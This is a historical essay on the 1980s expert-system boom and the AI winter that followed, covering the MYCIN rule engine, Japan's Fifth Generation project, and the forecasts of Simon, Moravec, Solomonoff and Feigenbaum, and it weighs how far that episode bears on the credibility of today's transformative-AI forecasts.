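# The 1980s AI boom and bust and the later credibility of transformative AI forecasts

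## AI and its funders before and during the 1980s boom

In the 1980s, governments and companies spent billions of dollars on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. Much of the excitement centred on expert systems, programs that use hand-written if-then rules from human specialists to tackle one narrow kind of problem. The boom was over by the end of the decade. Funding for AI, interest in it and trust in its promises all fell, and the following period became known as the AI winter.

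The AI slump of almost forty years ago still affects whether people believe AI forecasts, because they use it as a precedent. Some researchers and company leaders now predict human-level AI, which could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, or transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A common reply is that the field has made such claims before. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had encountered the view that past hype makes today's projections likely to be too optimistic. The economist Timothy Taylor argued more cautiously in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020). Taylor wrote that early overoptimism does not prove that later optimism is unfounded, but it does suggest that the people who know most about AI may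 be too excited by its advances to see how hard the remaining problems are.

The precedent is also older than the 1980s. The researchers who sold expert systems were already recovering from one round of broken promises.

### The first wave

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon also said,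 without giving a date, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds.

The reasoning behind this was plausible. Computers could already solve problems for which someone had an exact procedure, but most of what managers and scientists do is not like that. Simon and Newell thought computers could take on such work by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search when no exact procedure is practical. Their own program had found proofs of theorems in logic, though Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

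Predictions like these mattered because AI depended on a few sponsors. The historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons for this dependence in his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023): a few well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had nothing to sell. The main sponsor was ARPA (later DARPA), the US defence research agency, which funded favoured groups without competitive review and did not ask for specific results. Colin Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) credits the 1957 predictions with winning ARPA's attention. That may give one speech too much weight, since ARPA funded many kinds of computing research, and Haigh notes that AI received little money compared with air defence and missile guidance.

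Machine translation ran into trouble first. The US government had spent about $20 million on it and related work in ten years, according to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (1966), a chapter in the report of a scientific panel known as ALPAC. The panel set a strict standard of useful translation with no human translating or editing. In another chapter, *The Present State of Machine Translation*, it concluded that nobody had met this standard for general scientific text or was about to. A Georgetown University team tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed human editors. The edited version took slightly longer than an ordinary human translation and cost more. In tests on physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension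 was 29 percent lower.

The panel also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration next to recent output. The old sentences were easier to read, because the demonstrators had worked with simple or selected text. The panel called such early results "deceptively encouraging". It still recommended funding basic research on language and computers, but the translation projects dwindled. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still running them.

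The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the same thing was happening across the field. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, had recruited him to evaluate Newell and Simon's programme (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Chess was the best example. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

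Dreyfus attributed this to researchers' assumption that intelligence was a continuum, so that any progress on easy tasks counted as progress towards hard ones. He compared them to the alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Dreyfus instead divided intelligence into four areas. Programmers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal systems such as logic or noughts and crosses. The other two were complex formal systems such as chess, and everyday activities such as using language. People manage these by sensing what deserves attention before they start to calculate, telling the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. Dreyfus saw no way to break such abilities down into the discrete steps of a program.

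Newell and Simon attacked Dreyfus's paper. Fifty years later, Muehlhauser judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus also wrote that real progress in the two hard areas would need computers "of an entirely different sort". That claim went too far, since digital computers now beat every human at chess and converse in ordinary language. Muehlhauser charitably interprets Dreyfus as often using "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the techniques of the day.

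In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, divided the field into three kinds of work. He found some respectable results in two of them, advanced automation and the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. The third, the attempt to build general-purpose robots and problem solvers, was supposed to join the other two into one science, but Lighthill thought it was failing.

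Lighthill thought the general cause was the combinatorial explosion. If a program solves problems by trying out sequences of steps, with ten options at each step, it faces a hundred sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further ahead. The programs that avoided this were the ones people had given a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. Lighthill's example was DENDRAL, a Stanford University program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

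Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, shows from the archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Neither point makes the technical criticism wrong. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his long career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he at least did not adopt that view for the council.

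### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The usual histories describe an AI winter before the 1980s boom, which Wikipedia has dated from 1974 to 1980. In Garvey's account, ARPA lost patience when the promised machines failed to appear. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that colleagues who had promised too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. By his account, ARPA eventually cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

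Haigh argues that AI grew during the supposed downturn of the 1970s. In 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the decade. Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered, and suspects that their experience came to be treated as the whole field's history because their graduates gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser also cites, likewise called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

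However, membership figures measure interest, not how much money researchers had, since joining a society costs little. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if ARPA and the British council cut off some prominent groups while the field spread to many more universities. The 1970s do not meet the definition used here, which requires money, interest and trust all to fall, because interest rose. Trust, however, seems to have fallen. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to middle 1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had begun to guard against optimistic predictions.

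### How an expert system works

Lighthill had observed, as a criticism, that programs worked only when people filled them with knowledge. Researchers next built on this observation and began supplying that knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who had led the work on DENDRAL, set out to capture what specialists know, one speciality at a time.

MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, is an example of the method. It stored its knowledge as rules like these two, both slightly shortened here. The first is Rule 27, as worded on the University of Texas page *Rule-Based Systems*. The second is Rule 37, from Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* (1984).

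- If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.
- If the identity of the organism is uncertain, and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is the result of a standard staining test, and an anaerobic organism grows without oxygen. So the two rules match on stain and shape but differ on oxygen.

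A separate program, the inference engine, links the rules together. As Buchanan and Shortliffe explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), it can work forwards. Given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it concludes C. MYCIN mainly worked backwards. It started from the goal of identifying the organism and collected every rule that could bear on it. Rule 27 required the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen, so finding each of these became a goal in turn. Suppose there were a third rule, invented here for illustration: "if the organism grew only in the bottle without oxygen, then it is probably anaerobic (0.8)". The engine would try that rule next, and when it had no rules left to try, it would prompt the doctor for the answer.

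The numbers are certainty factors, which run from -1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied the certainty factor of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. If the stain and the shape are certain and the oxygen result has a factor of 0.8, Rule 27 supports *Bacteroides* at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, it adds half of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

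Keeping the rules separate from the engine mattered commercially because the engine could be reused. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from MYCIN to make EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that anyone could fill with rules about another subject. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a "knowledge engineer" filled such a shell by interviewing a specialist, drafting rules, running them on test cases, tracing each mistake back through the chain of rules and asking the specialist what should change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a high-performing professional.

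Most of this software was written in Lisp, a programming language designed for lists of symbols rather than numbers. Lisp programmers don't have to plan memory use in advance, but the computer has to manage memory while the program runs, which ordinary machines of the time did slowly. Lisp machines were expensive workstations with custom processors designed to run the language efficiently. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold them.

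### The boom in dates

The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. Feigenbaum alone co-founded three companies. Governments also funded AI, many of them out of fear of Japan. The table gives the main events. Its dates for the Lisp machine collapse and the 1988 cut come from an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*.

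| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | The computer maker DEC begins using XCON, an expert system that configures customers' orders | Haigh |
| 1981 | Japan announces the Fifth Generation project, a national programme (1982 to 1992) to build parallel computers for logical inference | Garvey |
| 1983 | DARPA starts Strategic Computing, a billion-dollar machine intelligence programme | Haigh |
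| From 1983 | Thirteen US corporations back a research consortium, MCC; Britain launches the Alvey programme and the European Community launches ESPRIT | Garvey |
| 1983 | Two veterans of earlier AI research, Peter Hart and Richard Duda, found Syntelligence, an expert system company | Haigh |
| 1984 | Researchers at the field's main American conference warn of a possible "AI winter" | Haigh |
| 1987 | The market for Lisp machines collapses | *AI winter* |
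| 1988 | Strategic Computing cancels new spending on AI | *AI winter* |
| 1992–1993 | The Fifth Generation project ends, then Strategic Computing | Garvey |

### Accuracy, credibility and money

People who cite this history often confuse the accuracy of forecasts, their credibility, and the returns to investors. A forecast is accurate if what it describes happens on time. It is credible to the extent that funders, scientists and the public are willing to act on it. Investors in a technology may make or lose money whether or not the forecasts about it were good.

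Simon's chess prediction shows that a forecast's credibility can differ greatly from its accuracy. On Garvey's account, ARPA found it credible enough in the late 1950s, although the mathematician Richard Bellman complained at once that such claims were "not scientific writing". By the early 1970s it was an embarrassment. Then in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The forecast was badly wrong about the date but right that a computer could do it. In an email the following year (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), Simon called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment was generous, since each prediction had specified "within ten years".

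Credible pessimists can also be wrong. In a report written in 1972 that was very influential in Britain, Lighthill said that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". By the end of the century, machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that most companies came to use for their records. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, and both were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. The database firms thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses, while the market for expert system software collapsed. Investors in Lisp machines were making an even narrower bet, which could fail even if AI advanced, because customers might stop wanting special hardware. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of those years was mainly about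 useful, narrow programs. Most 1980s investors were not betting on human-level AI, so their losses are poor evidence about forecasts of more general AI.

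## What researchers, promoters and critics predicted in print

### Knowledge as national wealth

Edward Feigenbaum, whose group had built MYCIN, promised the public much more than useful, narrow programs. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plan for intelligent computers and the danger they thought it posed to the United States. A version published in the magazine *Creative Computing* the next year (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) began with economics. They wrote that nations had once grown rich through land, labour and capital, but would in future depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. The sociologist Daniel Bell had already forecast a "postindustrial" society built around theoretical knowledge, and employment figures seemed to support the idea. Farming had occupied nearly 40 percent of American workers in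 1900 but only 3 percent by the early 1980s, and labour economists expected factory work to decline in the same way. If most people were going to work with knowledge, a machine that multiplied their output would have profound economic effects.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought such machines already existed in a crude form. They compared AI with the motor car of 1890, which was hand-built and awkward but plainly a car. They wrote that the programs of the day often reasoned as well as the people who had instructed them, or better. Japan now meant to mass-produce these machines, as Henry Ford had done with the car.

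The Japanese government had announced about $450 million of seed money over ten years and expected companies to match or double it. The computers were meant to converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited the project's new institute in Tokyo in August 1982, they found forty researchers with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a larger machine elsewhere. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had insisted on staff under 35 and had just told the hardware team to cut its two-year schedule to eighteen months. Some of the companies involved had sent staff only because the government pressed them to, and expected an international embarrassment. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported all this but still thought the project had a better chance than sceptics supposed, since even partial success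 would put Japan well ahead in the information business. They suggested that Japan might hold an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s.

They called for an American national programme to begin at once. In the book, as Garvey quotes it, they warned that the United States might otherwise become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

The weak point in this argument is the move from economics to technology. Knowledge can become the main source of wealth even if rule-based programs can't hold much of it. If most of what specialists know is hard to write down as rules, Japan could have carried out its plan in full and gained little. By the mid-1990s, Japan had no such advantage and its economy had slumped.

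Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed the book with open hostility in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He noted that Simon and Newell had announced machines that think, learn and create a quarter of a century earlier. By their standards, he argued, the Japanese had little left to do, but if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim". He also predicted that over the coming decade the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware, "but nothing radically in advance of American designs", a prediction that has held up much better than the forecast of Japanese dominance.

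Part of the review criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck's scholarship. They had written that the last published work of John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, was a long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence. Weizenbaum knew of no such document. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had also promised reasons other than defence for an American programme, but Weizenbaum found none in the next forty pages. The three exchanged letters in the December issue, but the reply to the review was mostly jokes and did not supply the von Neumann reference.

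Weizenbaum's deeper objection was moral and applied even if the technology worked. The book described a "geriatric robot" that would never tire of an old person's stories. Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered that the robot was an obvious "sendup". Weizenbaum replied that even the machinery they had invented as a joke "can (and will) be created". The book also described an intelligent newspaper that would learn a reader's tastes by watching what made them laugh or fume. Chatbots that keep people company and news feeds that track users' reactions are now common. They arrived decades later than the book's readers would have expected, and they owe little to hand-written rules or to Japan's inference computers.

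### Threats in place of promises

Garvey asks why funders paid for AI again after being disappointed once. In Garvey's view, AI researchers could no longer raise money by promising intelligent machines, so Feigenbaum sought funding by warning that Japan would build them first. Timing is part of the evidence. In October 1981, Feigenbaum gave an invited keynote in Tokyo that praised the Japanese project and called for more international collaboration. Immediately after returning home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm about the project.

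Garvey also considers the threat empty. Japan had designed the project around basic research, with no plan to produce commercial products, let alone dominate the world economy. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, took a similar view of Japan's motives in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He thought the Japanese were trying to break a habit of copying foreign technology. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had noticed this motive too, and described Fuchi as almost on a personal campaign against the stereotype of the energetic but uncreative Japanese engineer.

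Haigh agrees that the campaign worked, and that fear of Japan raised AI budgets in the 1980s as fear of the Soviet Union had earlier. Feigenbaum's warning still relied on the old promise that intelligent machines could be built, because news that a rival was building them would alarm only people who thought it possible. By 1983 he could make that promise believable by pointing to systems such as XCON, already in daily use at DEC. The threat added urgency and gave governments a reason to pay for something that companies were already buying.

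### Extrapolating computer power to the brain

Few people in these years put a date on human-level AI, and the field's founders had learned to be vague. In 1977, according to Muehlhauser, McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and somewhere between five and 500 years. By 1981 Marvin Minsky, McCarthy's fellow pioneer, was giving a range of four to 400 years. Funders could not plan around ranges this wide, and it was almost impossible to prove them wrong.

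The people who gave dates mostly based them on hardware. Hans Moravec worked on computer vision as McCarthy's student at Stanford in the early 1970s and disagreed with him about what was holding AI back. McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec saw a large computer fail to process simple images in real time and concluded that it was far too slow.

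To estimate how much speed a machine would need, Moravec started with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. It detects edges and movement, which robot vision programs also do, so one can count the computer operations needed for the same job. In a later version of the calculation Moravec spelled out the numbers. The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

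1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion operations per second.

Based on the number of nerve cells, Moravec estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to about ten thousand retinas, or 10 trillion operations per second. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that matching the retina would take one Cray 2, then a leading supercomputer, and matching the brain would take ten thousand.

The answer depends heavily on the method. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how the estimates and dates changed over thirty years. The table follows that account, except for the prices in the 1988 row, which come from his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

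| Date of forecast | Operations per second for a brain | When a computer would reach that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, given the effort spent on weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion (scaling by volume instead of cell count) | By about 2030 for $1,000 |

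The early forecasts were the boldest. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec thought that engineers could close a million-fold gap in computing power in ten years, and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded the effort required, so the forecast failed without really being tested.

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast was good. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console released in 2020 for $500, has about the same peak speed. Since the console is plainly not a mind, either Moravec's figure is too low or, as McCarthy had maintained, machines lacked more than speed.

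Moravec's forecasts of what machines would do with the speed have a mixed record. In 1991 he expected mass-produced robots with the brainpower of a reptile to be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that learn by 2020, robots that rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason by 2040. After 2050, he thought, machines could replace people in every essential task. The household robots did not arrive on time, and general-purpose robots are still not common in homes in late 2026. Programs that reason, write and calculate have advanced much faster. This partly fits Moravec's explanation, in the same essay, that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect in animals. Moravec was more clearly wrong about method. He listed neural networks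 and massive parallelism with expert systems among the fads of the 1980s, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks running on massively parallel hardware.

The AI researcher David Waltz used the same kind of extrapolation in a Winter 1988 *Daedalus* essay on the prospects for truly intelligent machines.

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting that launched the field, put theory before hardware. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) laid out a series of milestones, starting with a general theory of problem solving, which would probably take between 2 and 25 years. Machines that improve themselves and machines that learn from ordinary English text would follow within another five or ten years. A few years later, a machine would have roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for. These steps add up to a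 date between about 1995 and the mid-2020s. Solomonoff allowed that the theory might take as long as 50 years, which would move the latest date to the late 2040s.

The essay's most striking part deals with what would happen next. Solomonoff supposed that intelligent machines would join the computer scientists who make computers cheaper. Let *c* be the size of this mixed community (1 at the start), *x* the computing power that a dollar buys (also 1 at the start), and *R* the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then:

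- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows faster when money buys more computing.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of fixed size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Because of the squared term, *c* grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity in a finite time, about eleven years if *R* is 0.1. Solomonoff did not believe *c* would actually become infinite, but he thought that the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and that the resulting inventions would be like receiving relativity, aircraft, lasers and computers all in one year.

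The model assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but Solomonoff gave no data for this. He guessed that computing power equal to a brain's cost about $10 million in 1985, and conceded in an afterword that this might be three to ten times too low. Moravec's estimate of ten thousand Cray 2s would have cost vastly more. Even so, the likelier range of dates looks respectable. By 2026 AI systems had matched or surpassed human specialists on many problems in mathematics and programming, though without the general theory that Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck.

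### Warnings from inside the field

Moravec and Solomonoff both disliked the commercial boom. Solomonoff complained that expert systems were drawing bright graduate students away from general theory. Other researchers told the business press that they doubted the products themselves. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that the new fad for AI would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as had happened before. In 1984 the article's reporter wrote that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI professor at Yale, saw little new in expert systems. They thought the programming techniques were about 20 years old and had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

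Researchers discussed these worries publicly at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing had collapsed because its autonomous vehicles would not run. In this scenario, the Fifth Generation project had gone nowhere, every start-up had failed, large companies had lost interest, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". McDermott said that "some" called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, so the phrase was already in use before the panel met. Minsky was not on the panel, although popular histories often credit the warning to him and Schank.

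McDermott did not expect the winter he described, or even a milder version of it. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as McDermott had described. The description was close but not exact, since the Japanese government did not drop its project and ran it to its planned end in 1992.

Schank gave the most detailed account of how a collapse might start. He said large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had read a book or two. The groups would disappoint, and company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank wanted people to ask any company starting an AI group, "When do you expect what?" He also recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He had not done it, and now thought fifty years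 might not be enough.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He worried that people who saw a modest system work assumed that 30,000 rules or faster hardware would overcome its limits. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, predicted many failures and a shakeout among makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought that government money would continue and probably increase. When an audience member recalled that DARPA had dropped a speech recognition programme after five years, Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil". He was right about the companies, but four years later DARPA stopped new spending on AI in Strategic Computing.

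John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed XCON, was the most optimistic panellist. He doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI. He expected them to learn what the technology could do and be pleased with whatever help they got. An audience member then challenged the panel to name successful systems other than McDermott's. McDermott named three, but did not know how much their owners used them or how much money the systems saved.

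Part of the worst case was already visible. Three years before the Lisp machine market collapsed, a man in the room from one of the 50 largest American companies said his group of four was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" and talked about "knowledge systems" instead of expert systems. He presented this as a sensible way to manage expectations.

The transcript is good evidence that senior researchers saw the danger at the height of the boom. It is weaker evidence that they predicted the slump, because although they gave it its name, most of them thought it was unlikely to happen.

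Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked the AI of the 1960s, had fewer doubts. In 1986 he published *Mind over Machine* with his brother Stuart, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The brothers argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly do not. An experienced driver or nurse has met thousands of cases and sees at once what the present one requires. They said that experts pressed for rules will give the ones they learned as beginners, and that a program built on those rules will be competent at best. This contradicted Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules could match a high-performing professional. Even John McDermott, who built expert systems, told the panel that one could expect them at most to perform as well as the experts, and that everyone would be delighted with a good deal less.

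In the late 1980s the Dreyfus brothers wrote that reality had "begun to assert itself" (quoted in Garvey). They expected another winter and thought it unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that did not perform as promised. The boom was already faltering by then, so this prediction counts less as a forecast than their argument about rules, which they had published while companies were still buying.

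### Human-level AI or narrow products?

Muehlhauser's judgement that the hype concerned narrow commercial systems fits what customers wanted. John McDermott told the panel that when people discussed a system for a particular problem, he was often the one who suggested a grander role for it. Mitchell Waldrop, who covered AI for *Science*, likewise had the impression that the general public had sublime confidence in computer scientists but low expectations about particulars. Forecasts of human-level AI were also scarce. The collection of predictions Muehlhauser used had only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. It seems to have missed Solomonoff's, but four would still be very few, and none of the three men was selling expert systems.

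The promoters' own words are evidence against this reading. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that humanity stood before "a singularity", and asked what would happen once everyone had access to machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence". Tohru Moto-oka, the titular head of the Japanese project, said its computers would take over physical labour and eliminate "distortions in values", a phrase that alarmed Weizenbaum. Some of this reached investors. Schank told the panel about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies. The developer believed that putting all of somebody's knowledge into a computer produced something "just like a person". When Schank said nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

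On balance, people bought expert systems as narrow tools, while the case for national programmes drew on much larger claims, which rarely came with dates. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave a date for Japan's economic advantage but none for machines surpassing people, so the end of the boom could not refute the second prediction.

Their central claim was that a great many specialised programs, each holding the knowledge of one profession, would together change the source of national wealth. This is a forecast of transformative AI, but it does not fit the choice between human-level AI and narrow products, because it does not require any single machine to match a human in every ability. The forecast had not come true by the only date they gave.

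## National programmes: written targets against results

Feigenbaum and McCorduck attached few dates to their larger claims. Officials seeking public money for machine intelligence had to be more specific. In Japan and at DARPA, they wrote down what their machines would do, how fast and by when, so one can compare the targets with the results. Both programmes came much closer to their targets for computing speed than to their targets for the tasks computers would perform.

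### What Japan planned

In 1979 JIPDEC, a non-profit centre that promotes computing in Japan, began a study of the computers the country would need in the 1990s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had requested the study. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) began with Japan's social problems. The country had little land or oil, its population was ageing at an unprecedented rate, and productivity had barely changed in farming, fishing, distribution and public services. JIPDEC's committee, led by Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, expected fifth-generation computers to be widely used in the 1990s and to help with all these problems.

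The plan included speech, pictures and everyday conversation so that people without training could use the computers. A user would even be able to describe a task in ordinary words and have the computer write the program. The official summary, JIPDEC (1982), listed machine translation, question answering, and speech and image understanding among the basic applications. Press accounts of the plan added figures: a 100,000-word Japanese–English dictionary, translation that was about 90 percent accurate, and 95 percent accuracy with continuous speech.

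According to the summary, the machines' intelligence would also improve until it came to "approach that of a human being". In another English text, quoted by the computer scientist Brian Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* in the mid-1980s, Moto-oka wrote that intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". This was a stronger claim, because matching human intelligence would mean human-level AI, while almost any progress could count as approaching it.

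The engineering target was much easier to check. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relayed an account by Koichi Furukawa, who had helped plan the project. The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A logical inference is a single step of reasoning from a rule.

This target followed from the belief at ICOT, the institute that ran the project, that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the central function of future computers. ICOT reasoned that if people could write their knowledge as rules, a computer could reason by combining them, and one that did so very quickly should be good at everything that depends on knowledge, including language. ICOT therefore began with Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer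 searches for what follows from them. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, expected inference machines to replace general-purpose computers.

### What the Fifth Generation project delivered

According to Kahaner, MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991, and an estimated 3.6 billion in an extra eleventh year. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gave the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, and counted around 100 young engineers. The government came close to spending the $450 million it had announced. Companies had been expected to match or double this sum, but MITI paid the whole official budget, and the companies lent staff.

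ICOT's engineers first built a workstation for Prolog and wrote its operating system entirely in an extended version of the language. But the whole plan depended on parallel machines, and Prolog could not express that several processors should work on parts of a problem at once. A researcher, Ueda, designed a new logic language that could, and ICOT built the rest of the project on it. Furukawa considered this language the project's most important achievement.

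Progress on the machines looked slow from outside. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted an American observer who said ICOT's machine had 64 processors, "quite a step down" from the 1,000 first announced. But Fuchi called progress very satisfactory, and in 1992 ICOT declared the prototype complete.

One can estimate the speed of ICOT's last machines from Furukawa's forecasts. He expected a circuit board of around 2000 to perform about 20 million inferences per second, a hundred times more than a board in those machines. Each of their boards held one processor, so a processor managed roughly 200,000 inferences per second. If no processor ever had to wait for another, about 500 would reach 100 million inferences per second and 5,000 would reach a billion. ICOT therefore probably met the lower end of its speed target but not the upper end, which Furukawa expected a cabinet-sized machine to reach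 around 2000.

| Target | Position when the project ended |
|---|---|
| Prototype with 1,000 processors | ICOT declared a prototype complete in 1992 |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | Lower end probably within reach, upper end still a forecast |
| Machine translation | ICOT had fast methods for analysing grammar, but no translation system of its own |
| Conversation in everyday language | An experimental program for understanding connected text |
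| Wide use in the 1990s | Large programs still needed ICOT's own machines in 1993 |
| Ten years | Eleven, then a two-year follow-on project |

Fast inference did not lead to the applications, largely because it did not supply the knowledge they needed. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) lists three problems facing better translation systems: how to represent knowledge in a computer, how to acquire large amounts of it, and how to process it. ICOT's hardware helped with processing, but people still had to write the dictionaries and the common-sense rules.

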